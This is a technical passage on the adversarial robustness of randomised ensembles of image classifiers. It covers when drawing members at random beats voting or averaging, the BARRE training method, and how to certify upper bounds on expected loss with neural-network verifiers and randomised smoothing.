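In Meunier and colleagues' line example, f₁ and f₂ never both answer +1, so g is always 0 or 1/2. A threshold below 1/2 answers +1 if either member does, and has a loss of 1 under attack. A higher threshold always answers −1 and has a loss of 1/2. These two losses average 3/4, which is also the loss from drawing f₁ or f₂ with equal probability.

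The better threshold achieves its lower worst-case loss by ignoring its input. Without an attack, it is wrong on half of the data, whereas the draw is wrong on only a quarter. Replacing a draw with a vote can therefore lower the worst-case loss while making the service worse for ordinary users.

The result also applies to Pinot and colleagues' drawing. If their count of 6.5 is right, one of the two possible votes fails on at most six points, because a deterministic classifier fails on a whole number of points.

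The two theorems are consistent because a penalty for each moved input favours randomising. Suppose the penalty κ is 0.3 and a perturbation lowers the probability of a right answer from 1 to 0.5. Against the random draw, the attacker gains 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The same perturbation fools half of the thresholds, and the attacker gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 against each of those, which averages 0.35 over all thresholds. The draw is better for the defender because the attacker incurs the full penalty for only half a chance of success.

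Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also identify lists of classifiers for which a draw can't help. This holds if, for any two classifiers in the list, the list also includes one that answers +1 only on the union of their +1 regions and another that answers +1 only on the overlap, because the list then already contains every vote the defender could need. Linear classifiers don't meet this condition, since the overlap of two half-planes usually isn't a half-plane. A defender limited to linear classifiers may therefore gain from a draw, even though a more complicated deterministic classifier would do at least as well.

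### What changes with more labels

With three or more labels, the threshold argument fails because g is no longer a single number that the attacker can only raise or lower. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised classifier can then beat every deterministic one, even if the defender may use any classifier.

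Their example has five equally likely inputs, each with its own label, arranged in a ring. The attacker can move two inputs to the same point only if they are neighbours. A deterministic classifier has to choose one label at each meeting point, so it can't protect two neighbours at once. It protects at most two of the five inputs, so its lowest possible loss is 3/5. A classifier that chooses between the two labels by coin flip at each meeting point is right half the time on every input, for a loss of 1/2.

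With only two labels, the labels would have to alternate around such a ring, so the number of inputs would be even. A deterministic classifier could then protect every other input and do as well as the coin flip.

The advantage can be much larger. If the attacker can move any two of K differently labelled inputs to the same point, but never three, a deterministic classifier can protect only one input, so its loss is 1 − 1/K. A randomised classifier's loss is still only 1/2. With ten labels, the deterministic loss is 0.9 and the randomised loss is 0.5. In the paper's example, each input lies at distance 1 from the origin along its own axis, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1/√2.

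For randomising to help, at least one of two structures has to be present:

- a group of inputs in which the attacker can merge every pair but not the whole group;
- an *odd hole* or *odd anti-hole* in the *conflict graph*, which joins every pair of inputs that the attacker can merge. An odd hole is a ring of five, seven or another larger odd number of inputs with no shortcuts between them. An odd anti-hole has the opposite pattern of connections.

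Only the holes and anti-holes matter for the ℓ∞ norm, because boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common point. Finding one of these structures doesn't prove a gain, because the gain also depends on how likely each input is. Checking for the structures is quick, but deciding whether the gain reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

These results concern finite sets of inputs and unrestricted classifiers. If the attacker can't merge any inputs with different labels, drawing a member at random can help only because the available members are imperfect.

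### When a draw beats its own members

An owner usually has a few trained networks, not every possible classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact formula for what a draw adds in that case. Let η_i be the worst-case loss of member i on its own, averaged over the data. For weights p,

$$R(p) = \sum_i p_i \eta_i - \text{average matching penny gap}.$$

The *matching penny gap* on an input is the total weight of the members that the attacker can fool separately, minus the largest total weight of members that one perturbation can fool. In the three-member example with a budget of 1, every η_i is 1. The gap is 1/3 for equal weights and 1/2 for the best weights, so the losses are 2/3 and 1/2.

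A draw beats the best member only if the average gap exceeds the extra loss from sometimes using worse members. In one of the paper's examples with linear classifiers, the two best members each have a loss of 1/3, while an equal draw has a loss of 1/4. But two members with parallel boundaries have no gap, because a perturbation that fools the more resistant one also fools the other.

For two members, Dbouk and Shanbhag turned this into a simple test. Let r be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either member but not both at once. Randomising helps exactly when r is greater than |η₁ − η₂|, in which case the best weights are 1/2 each and the loss is

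$$\frac{\eta_1 + \eta_2 - r}{2}.$$

If the two members' losses are 0.50 and 0.54 and r is 0.10, choosing between them at random with equal probability gives a loss of 0.47. If r is only 0.03, using the better member alone gives a lower loss than the random choice. Weights such as 0.9 and 0.1 can never be the unique optimum, so a search that finds one there has probably used a weak attack.

For three members, at least one of these ten sets of weights is always optimal: each member alone, each pair with weights of 1/2, each arrangement of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and equal weights for all three. For more than three members, the list becomes too long, so a subgradient method is used instead.

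They also derived a lower limit on what any draw can lose. With the members sorted from most to least robust,

$$R(p) \ge \min_k \frac{\eta_k}{k}.$$

An ensemble of two members, each with a loss of 0.6, has a loss of at least 0.3, and it reaches 0.3 only if the attacker can never fool both members at once. Adding a second member with more than twice the first member's loss can't bring the ensemble's loss below that of the first member alone.

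This kind of reasoning can expose an overstated result without a new attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag say that an attacker can fool the second member of Pinot and colleagues' ensembles on every input. Suppose the first member was as robust as Pinot and colleagues' single network, which kept an accuracy of 0.42. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the ensemble's accuracy would be at most 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.58, or about 0.45, but Pinot and colleagues reported 0.55.

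### Training members for a random draw

Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method, BARRE, is designed to produce members that are individually robust but don't fail together. It trains the first network by ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole ensemble, while the method periodically recalculates the member weights. Including the new network in the attack keeps it from becoming an easy target.

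The table gives accuracy under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ensembles have five members, except those built from ResNet-18, which have four. "Independent training" means adversarially training each member from a different random start, without doing anything else to make the members differ.

| Network and data | Single network | Independent training | MRBoost, drawn at random | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
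| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 46.66% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-10 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 48.91% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 51.82% | 52.13% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 17.69% | 19.65% | 21.04% | 21.11% |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-100 | 23.45% | 25.74% | 25.95% | 27.53% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 24.15% | 26.73% | 25.65% | 26.93% |

BARRE gained between 2.8 and 5.4 percentage points over a single network, but independent training alone achieved more than half of that gain in all six tests. The members still fail together on most images. If no ResNet-20 member was more robust than the first, the lower limit on the ensemble's CIFAR-10 loss would be 11.6%, far below the measured 52.65%.

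All these figures come from a modified version of ARC. The lattice climber later reduced the accuracy of another five-member BARRE ensemble by 3.8 points more than ARC did. An attack that much stronger would remove most or all of the gains in the table, unless it also lowered the single network's accuracy. Anyone who relies on these gains should retest them with both attacks.

The clearer benefit of randomising is that it reduces computation. With four members, a BARRE draw scored within 0.1 points of an MRBoost ensemble that averages scores on CIFAR-10, for all three network designs, and needed a quarter of the computation. Dbouk and Shanbhag also note that one larger, adversarially trained network can match an averaging ensemble in both robustness and computation, so an owner should consider that option too.

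### Replacing the draw with a majority vote

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) addresses the *derandomisation* of classifiers that add random noise to their inputs, and of procedures that certify them. Derandomisation turns a randomised classifier into a deterministic one that performs as well. One way to do this is to fix a set of random draws in advance and take a majority vote over them for every query.

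The vote works if the right answer has a probability clearly above 1/2 on every altered input. By Hoeffding's inequality, if that probability is at least 0.6, a vote over 350 independent draws is wrong on a given altered input with probability below 0.001. But once the draws are fixed, an attacker who knows them can search for an altered input on which the vote is wrong, so there must be enough draws to make the vote likely to be right on all altered inputs at once.

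The owner of a finite ensemble can run every member once and take a weighted vote instead of drawing members repeatedly. With two labels, the vote reduces the loss to 0 on any input where the random draw's worst-case loss was below 1/2, and raises it to 1 where it was above 1/2. The share of inputs with a worst-case loss of at least 1/2 can't exceed 2R(p), so the vote can at most double the loss. This bound is uninformative for the CIFAR ensembles in the table, where R(p) is close to or above 0.5. In the three-member example, the vote does double the loss, from 1/2 under the best draw to 1.

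A majority vote is one case of a threshold vote, with τ = 1/2. With two labels, an owner can instead test every threshold and keep the best, which in theory is never worse than drawing a member at random. Finding the best threshold requires a reliable attack on the vote at each threshold.

### Leaks, predictable draws and consistent answers

If the owner has chosen the best weights, leaking them does no harm, because Λ is calculated on the assumption that the attacker knows them. A leak does harm an owner who relies on keeping poor weights secret. In the three-member example with equal weights, an attacker who learns the weights can raise his guaranteed success rate from 1/2 to 2/3.

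A predictable draw is far more damaging. If the attacker knows which member will answer, he can choose a perturbation for that member, and the expected loss rises to the weighted average of the η_i. The increase equals the average matching penny gap, so randomising no longer has any benefit. In the three-member example, the loss rises from 1/2 to 1. Always using the most robust member would then be at least as good as any draw. The draw could be predictable if the random number generator has a guessable seed, or if the draw depends on something the attacker controls, such as the time of the request.

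Users may also object to getting different answers to the same query. If the members that answer +1 have total weight g, two identical queries get different answers with probability 2g(1 − g), which is 1/2 when the weight is evenly split. This may not matter for a spam filter, but it is hard to defend when someone appeals against a decision and gets a different result by resubmitting the same form.

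The owner could assign each user a fixed member, but this has the weakness to repeated attempts described earlier. The owner could instead choose the member by applying a secret key to the exact input, so that identical queries get identical answers. However, an attacker can still make repeated attempts, because changing one pixel slightly gives a new draw. A vote avoids both problems, but the owner has to run every member on every query. For the four ResNet-18 networks, that means 4.4 billion operations per image instead of 1.1 billion.

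## Certifying an upper bound on expected loss

An attack that fools members with a total weight of 0.6 proves that the worst-case loss is at least 0.6. An upper bound needs a certificate, which is a proof that holds for every perturbation within the budget. Attacks can't establish an upper bound, however many are run, because they may all miss a perturbation that causes a higher loss.

### What a certificate has to prove

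When the weights are fixed, the evaluator only has to consider single attacks. If no single attack within the budget causes an expected loss above β against the deployed weights, no randomised attack with the same budget does either, because its expected loss is an average over the single attacks it mixes. The proof must use the deployed weights, because a bound of 1/2 for the best weights may not hold for an ensemble that uses equal weights.

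The main mistake to avoid is treating a proof that no common perturbation exists as a bound on the expected loss. The proof shows only that every perturbation leaves at least one member right. With n equally weighted members, the loss can still be as high as (n − 1)/n, or 0.8 for five members. With unequal weights, it can reach 1 minus the smallest weight, or 0.9 for an ensemble with weights 0.9 and 0.1.

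In the three-member example, the members' scores always add up to at least 1.2 at a budget of 1, so the averaged ensemble is never wrong. No perturbation within that budget can fool all three members either, because their scores would then add up to 0 or less. But attack A still causes an expected loss of 2/3 when one member is drawn at random with equal weights.

With more than two labels, a certificate for the average doesn't even rule out a single perturbation that fools every member. Suppose that on a perturbed input, one member scores the right label 0.4 and label *a* 0.6, while another scores the right label 0.4 and label *b* 0.6. The right label has the highest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, but both members are wrong, so a random draw between them always fails.

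### From single members to groups

The simplest certificate comes from checking each member separately. If a verifier (a program that searches for such proofs) shows that no perturbation within the budget fools member 1, the attacker can fool at most the others, so the expected loss is at most their total weight. In the three-member example, the attacker can fool each member individually, so this bound is 1.

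Over a data set, the member-by-member bound guarantees that the draw's accuracy is at least the weighted average of the members' certified accuracies. This average can't exceed the highest certified accuracy, so the method can't show that a draw beats its best member. Any such advantage comes from the matching penny gap, so proving it requires a statement about several members at once.

A stronger certificate rules out groups. An evaluator *rules out* a group by proving that no perturbation within the budget fools all of its members. No loss pattern can then contain that group, so for every perturbation v within the budget,

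$$M(p,v) \;\le\; \max\Big\{ \sum_{i \in S} p_i \;:\; S \text{ contains no ruled-out group} \Big\}.$$

The bound is the weight of the heaviest group not ruled out. If the verifier can't determine whether the attacker can fool a group, the evaluator has to assume the attacker can. A member that passes the separate check counts as a ruled-out group of one, so the group bound is never looser than the member-by-member bound.

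In the example, fooling members 1 and 3 requires opposite changes to v_x, so they can't fail together, and neither can all three members. The heaviest groups left are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, which each weigh 2/3 under equal weights. Attack A achieves 2/3, so the bound is exact.

An owner who can still change the weights should choose the ones that minimise the bound. These weights solve the defender's linear programme from the previous section, with the remaining groups replacing the achievable patterns. With only {1, 3} ruled out, the best choice is (1/2, 0, 1/2), which gives a bound of 1/2. No certificate could go lower, because an attacker who flips a coin between A and B guarantees an expected loss of at least 1/2.

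| What the evaluator has proved | Bound for equal weights | Bound for the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond separate checks | 1 | 1 |
| No common perturbation | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Members 1 and 3 can't fail together | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Neither 1 nor 2 can fail together with 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The extra proof in the last row doesn't lower the bound, but it gives the owner more choice of weights that achieve it. Weights of (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) then also have a bound of 1/2, whereas the proof about members 1 and 3 alone would give them a bound of 3/4.

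With three members, the owner doesn't need a solver. The certified bound has the same form as the worst-case loss, so one of the ten sets of weights that Dbouk and Shanbhag identified is always optimal for it. (Their proof lists 12 kinds of input for three members, but there are 19. The list omits, for example, an input on which the attacker can fool {1, 2} or {2, 3} but no larger group. The result survives because the missing terms are linear on the same regions as the others.)

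For a data set, the evaluator finds the heaviest group left on each input, using the same weights throughout, and averages the results. The proofs about groups don't depend on the weights, so they remain valid if the owner changes the weights. Retraining one member invalidates only the proofs about groups that include it.

### How many groups need a proof

An ensemble of n members has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups, but an evaluator rarely has to check them all:

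- Ruling out a group settles every larger group that contains it.
- An attack that fools a group shows that no smaller group inside it can be ruled out. Running the attacks first therefore saves failed proofs.
- To prove a bound of β, only groups that weigh more than β matter. For a bound of 0.4 with five equal weights, ruling out the ten groups of three is enough.
- If several ruled-out groups have no members in common, every perturbation leaves at least one member right in each. With five equal weights, two separate pairs give a bound of 0.6 from two proofs.

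The last shortcut can greatly reduce the number of proofs needed. With twenty equally weighted members, proving a bound of 1/2 by ruling out every group of eleven would take 167,960 proofs. Ruling out ten separate pairs would give the same bound with only ten proofs. However, a pair is easier to fool than a larger group, so suitable pairs may not exist.

### Ruling out a group of neural networks

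A member's margin is the score of the right label minus the highest other score, and a tie counts as an error. A perturbation fools every member of a group if the largest margin in the group is 0 or less. An evaluator can therefore combine the members into one network that feeds them all the same perturbed input and outputs the largest margin, then use a verifier to try to prove that this output is positive for every perturbation within the budget. A verifier built for single networks can attempt this proof if it supports the operations involved.

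Bounding each member's score separately isn't enough. In the three-member example, member 1's score can fall to −0.3 and member 3's to −0.1, so the two ranges don't rule out a joint failure. But the scores, 0.7 − v_x and 0.9 + v_x, always add up to 1.6, so they can't both be 0 or less. A verifier that bounds each score by a linear function of the input can prove this by adding the functions, because the v_x terms cancel.

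If a sum of members' scores with non-negative weights stays positive for every perturbation within the budget, the attacker cannot fool all of those members at once. The choice of weights affects which budgets the proof covers. For members 2 and 3, the plain sum is 1.5 + v_x − v_y, which stays positive for budgets below 1.061. Weighting the scores by 0.4 and 0.6 extends the proof to budgets below 1.082, the exact point at which the attacker can fool both. For linear members with two labels, the minimax theorem guarantees that if the attacker cannot fool them all, some weighted sum proves it. For neural networks, the attacker may be unable to fool them all even when no weighted sum proves it.

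Adding labels adds cases, because the classifiers may choose different wrong labels. Proving the result by sums can require a separate sum for each combination of wrong labels. With ten labels, nine are wrong for any input, so a pair of classifiers can require 81 sums and a group of three can require 729.

Each check ends in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A counterexample is a perturbation that fools the whole group, so it raises the lower bound to at least the group's weight. As the evaluator settles more groups, the two bounds move closer together.

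### Joint certificates for ensembles

Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, proved robustness for three kinds of ensemble. One averages scores, one takes a majority vote, and one answers only if all members agree and otherwise rejects the input. They didn't cover random draws, but their results show how much the guarantees for the same members can differ depending on how the members are combined.

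An ensemble is *unanimity-robust* on an input if no perturbation makes every member give the same wrong label. This guarantee suits a system that rejects inputs on which the members disagree. If the system instead draws one member at random, the guarantee is weaker than showing that no single perturbation fools every member, because a perturbation could still make them all wrong with different labels.

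Jonas and Evans used an exact method based on mixed-integer programming, which worked only for very small networks. On two fully connected MNIST networks, with two and three layers, it finished within four minutes for more than 90% of 100 test images. For larger networks, with two convolutional and three linear layers each, they used a convex region that encloses every output the attacker could cause. This is faster but can fail to certify inputs that are safe.

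Each ensemble member was trained to resist attacks on certain digits only, so that the members would differ. The table gives the share of MNIST test images certified at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The "one member" column is for one example member of each ensemble.

| Ensemble | One member | All must agree | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network trained on all digits | 72.7% | – | – |
| Two members, even and odd digits | 38.0% | 74.7% | 75.9% |
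| Two members, similar digits grouped | 38.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Five members, two digits each | 16.7% | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| Ten members, one digit each | 8.5% | 85.4% | 85.6% |

As the ensembles grow, the guarantees improve for agreement and averaging but worsen for a random draw. If the other nine members of the largest ensemble resemble the one in the table, certifying each member separately guarantees an accuracy of only about 8.5% when all are equally likely to be drawn, compared with 72.7% for the single network. Proofs that cover several members together could raise the 8.5%, but probably not by much, because the training left each member unprotected on nine of the ten digits.

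The agreement rule also led the ten-member ensemble to reject 9.7% of unaltered images, though it mislabelled only 0.1%. For a majority vote of five members, checking each member separately certified almost no images, because at least three members had to pass the check on the same image.

Jonas and Evans prove that an ensemble is unanimity-robust if its average is robust against every wrong label. The average can fail even when a single member can be certified, although they describe the average as the less strict test. For example, a member that always favours the right label by 1 can be certified, but the average can still fail if another member can favour a wrong label by 3.

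### What current verifiers can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers each year on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven verifiers on 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked 13. The verifier α,β-CROWN came first both times.

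α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds on each layer's output and passes them on to the next layer. If the final bound doesn't settle the question, the program splits the problem into cases, such as whether a particular neuron is active, and bounds each case separately. Joint proofs can multiply the number of cases. If 20 neurons in each member need splitting, one member has up to about a million cases, while a pair has up to about a trillion.

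VNN-LIB 2.0, the 2026 release of the standard format for stating verification problems, suits ensembles better than version 1.0 because it lets one problem declare several networks. However, the 2026 tools fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they didn't recognise, so an evaluator should check that a tool accepts problems with several networks. Merging the ensemble's members into one network avoids the issue.

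Time is a tighter constraint. The competition allows at most six hours for a set of problems, or 3.6 minutes each for 100 images. At that rate, checking all ten pairs in a five-member ensemble on 100 images could take 60 hours, and checking all 31 groups could take 186. The competition includes networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but the tools can't necessarily verify them. There appears to be no published joint certificate for randomised ensembles of networks as large as those in the CIFAR-10 ensembles discussed earlier.

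Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. An evaluator can reduce the risk of error by running a second tool and by attacking every group that the first tool reports as ruled out.

Rounding can also cause errors. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but networks run on computers that round. In 2026, the competition stopped accepting counterexamples that lie even slightly outside the permitted inputs. It still gives full points for a counterexample that misses the output condition by at most 10⁻⁴, but such a counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. An evaluator can likewise require margins above 10⁻⁴ instead of 0, although rounding errors could still be larger than that.

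Verification problems usually describe the budget as a box, which suits the ℓ∞ norm. A box with an ℓ∞ budget of ε contains the whole ℓ2 ball of radius ε, so a bound proved for the box also holds for the ball but may be loose. In the three-member example, the box at ε = 1 lets the attacker fool members 2 and 3 together. The bound for weights (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) is therefore 3/4, although the true worst case for the ball is 1/2. For weights (1/2, 0, 1/2), the bound stays at 1/2.

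### The worst member as a limit

Separate checks do give a random draw one guarantee that averaging lacks. Let η_i again be the worst-case loss of member i over the data set, and R(p) that of the draw. The attacker must use the same perturbation against every member, so he can do no better than if he could choose a separate one for each:

$$R(p) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i \eta_i \;\le\; \max_i \eta_i .$$

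A randomised ensemble is therefore never worse than its worst member, and if all members are equally robust, drawing between them can't hurt.

A certificate requires the η_i to be proven upper bounds, not losses measured by attacks. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, BARRE trained five ResNet-20 members for CIFAR-10. Attacked separately, they had accuracies between 37.0% and 42.0%, with a mean of 39.8%. If these figures were proven lower bounds, drawing each member with equal probability would guarantee an accuracy of at least 39.8% under attack. The measured accuracy of this draw was 47.35%, but certifying any of the extra 7.5 points would require proofs about groups of members.

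An averaged ensemble can be worse than each of its members. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove this with two linear classifiers in the plane, whose scores for the correct label are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Their example has two equally likely inputs and an ℓ2 budget below 0.707.

| Input | Score of member 1 | Score of member 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | 1 | −2 |

On each of the two inputs, one member is right and the attacker cannot change its prediction, while the other is wrong by a larger margin. Each member alone has a worst-case loss of 1/2, and so does choosing between them with equal probability. Averaging their scores gives the wrong prediction on both inputs even without an attack, for a loss of 1.

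If every member gives the right label its highest score, so does the average. The average can therefore fail only where at least one member fails, so its worst-case loss is still at most the sum of the η_i. In this example, both the sum and the worst-case loss are 1.

Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that such examples don't show that averaging is more vulnerable in general. In the three-member example, averaging does better than drawing one member at random. The owner of an averaged ensemble has to certify the combined classifier, because certificates for the separate members give only the sum.

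### Randomised smoothing certifies something else

*Randomised smoothing* is the best-known way to certify large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Despite the similar name, it differs from a randomised ensemble because it randomises the input rather than the choice of classifier.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, restate the standard result for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If a noisy copy of the original input gets the right label with probability p_A, then after any perturbation of ℓ2 length up to ε that probability is at least

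$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The majority label is safe as long as this value stays above 1/2.

Suppose p_A is 0.9 and σ is 0.5. At a budget of 0.5, the formula gives 0.611, so the majority vote has a certified loss of 0. But a system that adds noise once and returns the result could be wrong with probability up to 0.389. The majority label is certified up to a budget of 0.641, where a single noisy answer could be wrong half the time. A certified majority label therefore guarantees only that the expected loss of a single noisy answer is below 1/2.

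Delattre and colleagues use a threshold well below 1/2 for filters that flag unsafe content, which gives larger certified budgets but weaker guarantees. At a threshold of 0.1, the certified budget in this example doubles to 1.28, but at that budget 90% of noisy answers could miss the unsafe content.

Smoothing can certify the expected loss of an ensemble that both adds noise and draws a member at random. The proof works for any function with values between 0 and 1, including the total weight of the members that classify the input correctly. If p_A is the probability of a correct answer over both the noise and the draw, the smoothing formula gives a lower limit on accuracy under attack. This method doesn't require checking groups of members, and it works for networks of any size. But the noise usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and the result doesn't apply to the same ensemble without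 noise.

In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) give a simpler bound for classifiers that add Gaussian noise and answer once. They show that an attack can raise the expected loss by at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. In the example above, this adds 0.383 to the original loss of 0.1, for a bound of 0.483. This is looser than 0.389, but it applies directly to the average loss over a data set. They report a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, using models with an accuracy above 0.82 without an attack.

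In practice, evaluators estimate p_A from a sample, and the sampling error can weaken the certificate considerably. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the right label, Hoeffding's inequality gives p_A ≥ 0.841 with 99.9% confidence. The bound on the expected loss then rises from 0.389 to 0.50. With 9,000 right out of 10,000, the bound is 0.428. A randomised ensemble without noise avoids this error, because the evaluator can compute its expected loss exactly.

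### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a worst-case figure only if the report specifies the game it refers to and gives both an upper and a lower bound. The table lists what to include, with the three-member example filled in.

| Item | Three-member example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Order of moves | Defender fixes the weights, attacker knows them, new draw for each query | The loss can be lower if the defender chooses last, and higher if one draw serves many queries |
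| Member weights | 1/3 each | A bound for other weights may not hold |
| Budget rule | ℓ2 length at most 1 for every perturbation | A different norm, or a limit on the average size, allows different attacks |
| Lower bound from attacks | 2/3, by A | The true worst case can't be lower |
| Certified upper bound | 2/3, because members 1 and 3 can't fail together | The true worst case can't be higher |
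| Sampling error | None | An estimate needs a confidence level |
| Scope | One input | Averaging separate game values over a data set understates the loss from shared weights |

The budget rule needs care when an input has several parts. Delattre and colleagues show that separate certificates for text and images don't combine into a certificate against an attacker who changes both.

The two bounds will usually be far apart for neural networks, but the report should give both. Suppose attacks on 1,000 test images cause an average loss of 0.48, and the certified upper bound averages 0.71. The average worst-case loss on those images is between these two values. For new images from the same source, Hoeffding's inequality widens the range to between 0.44 and 0.75 with 95% confidence, provided the owner didn't use the test images to train the members or choose the weights.
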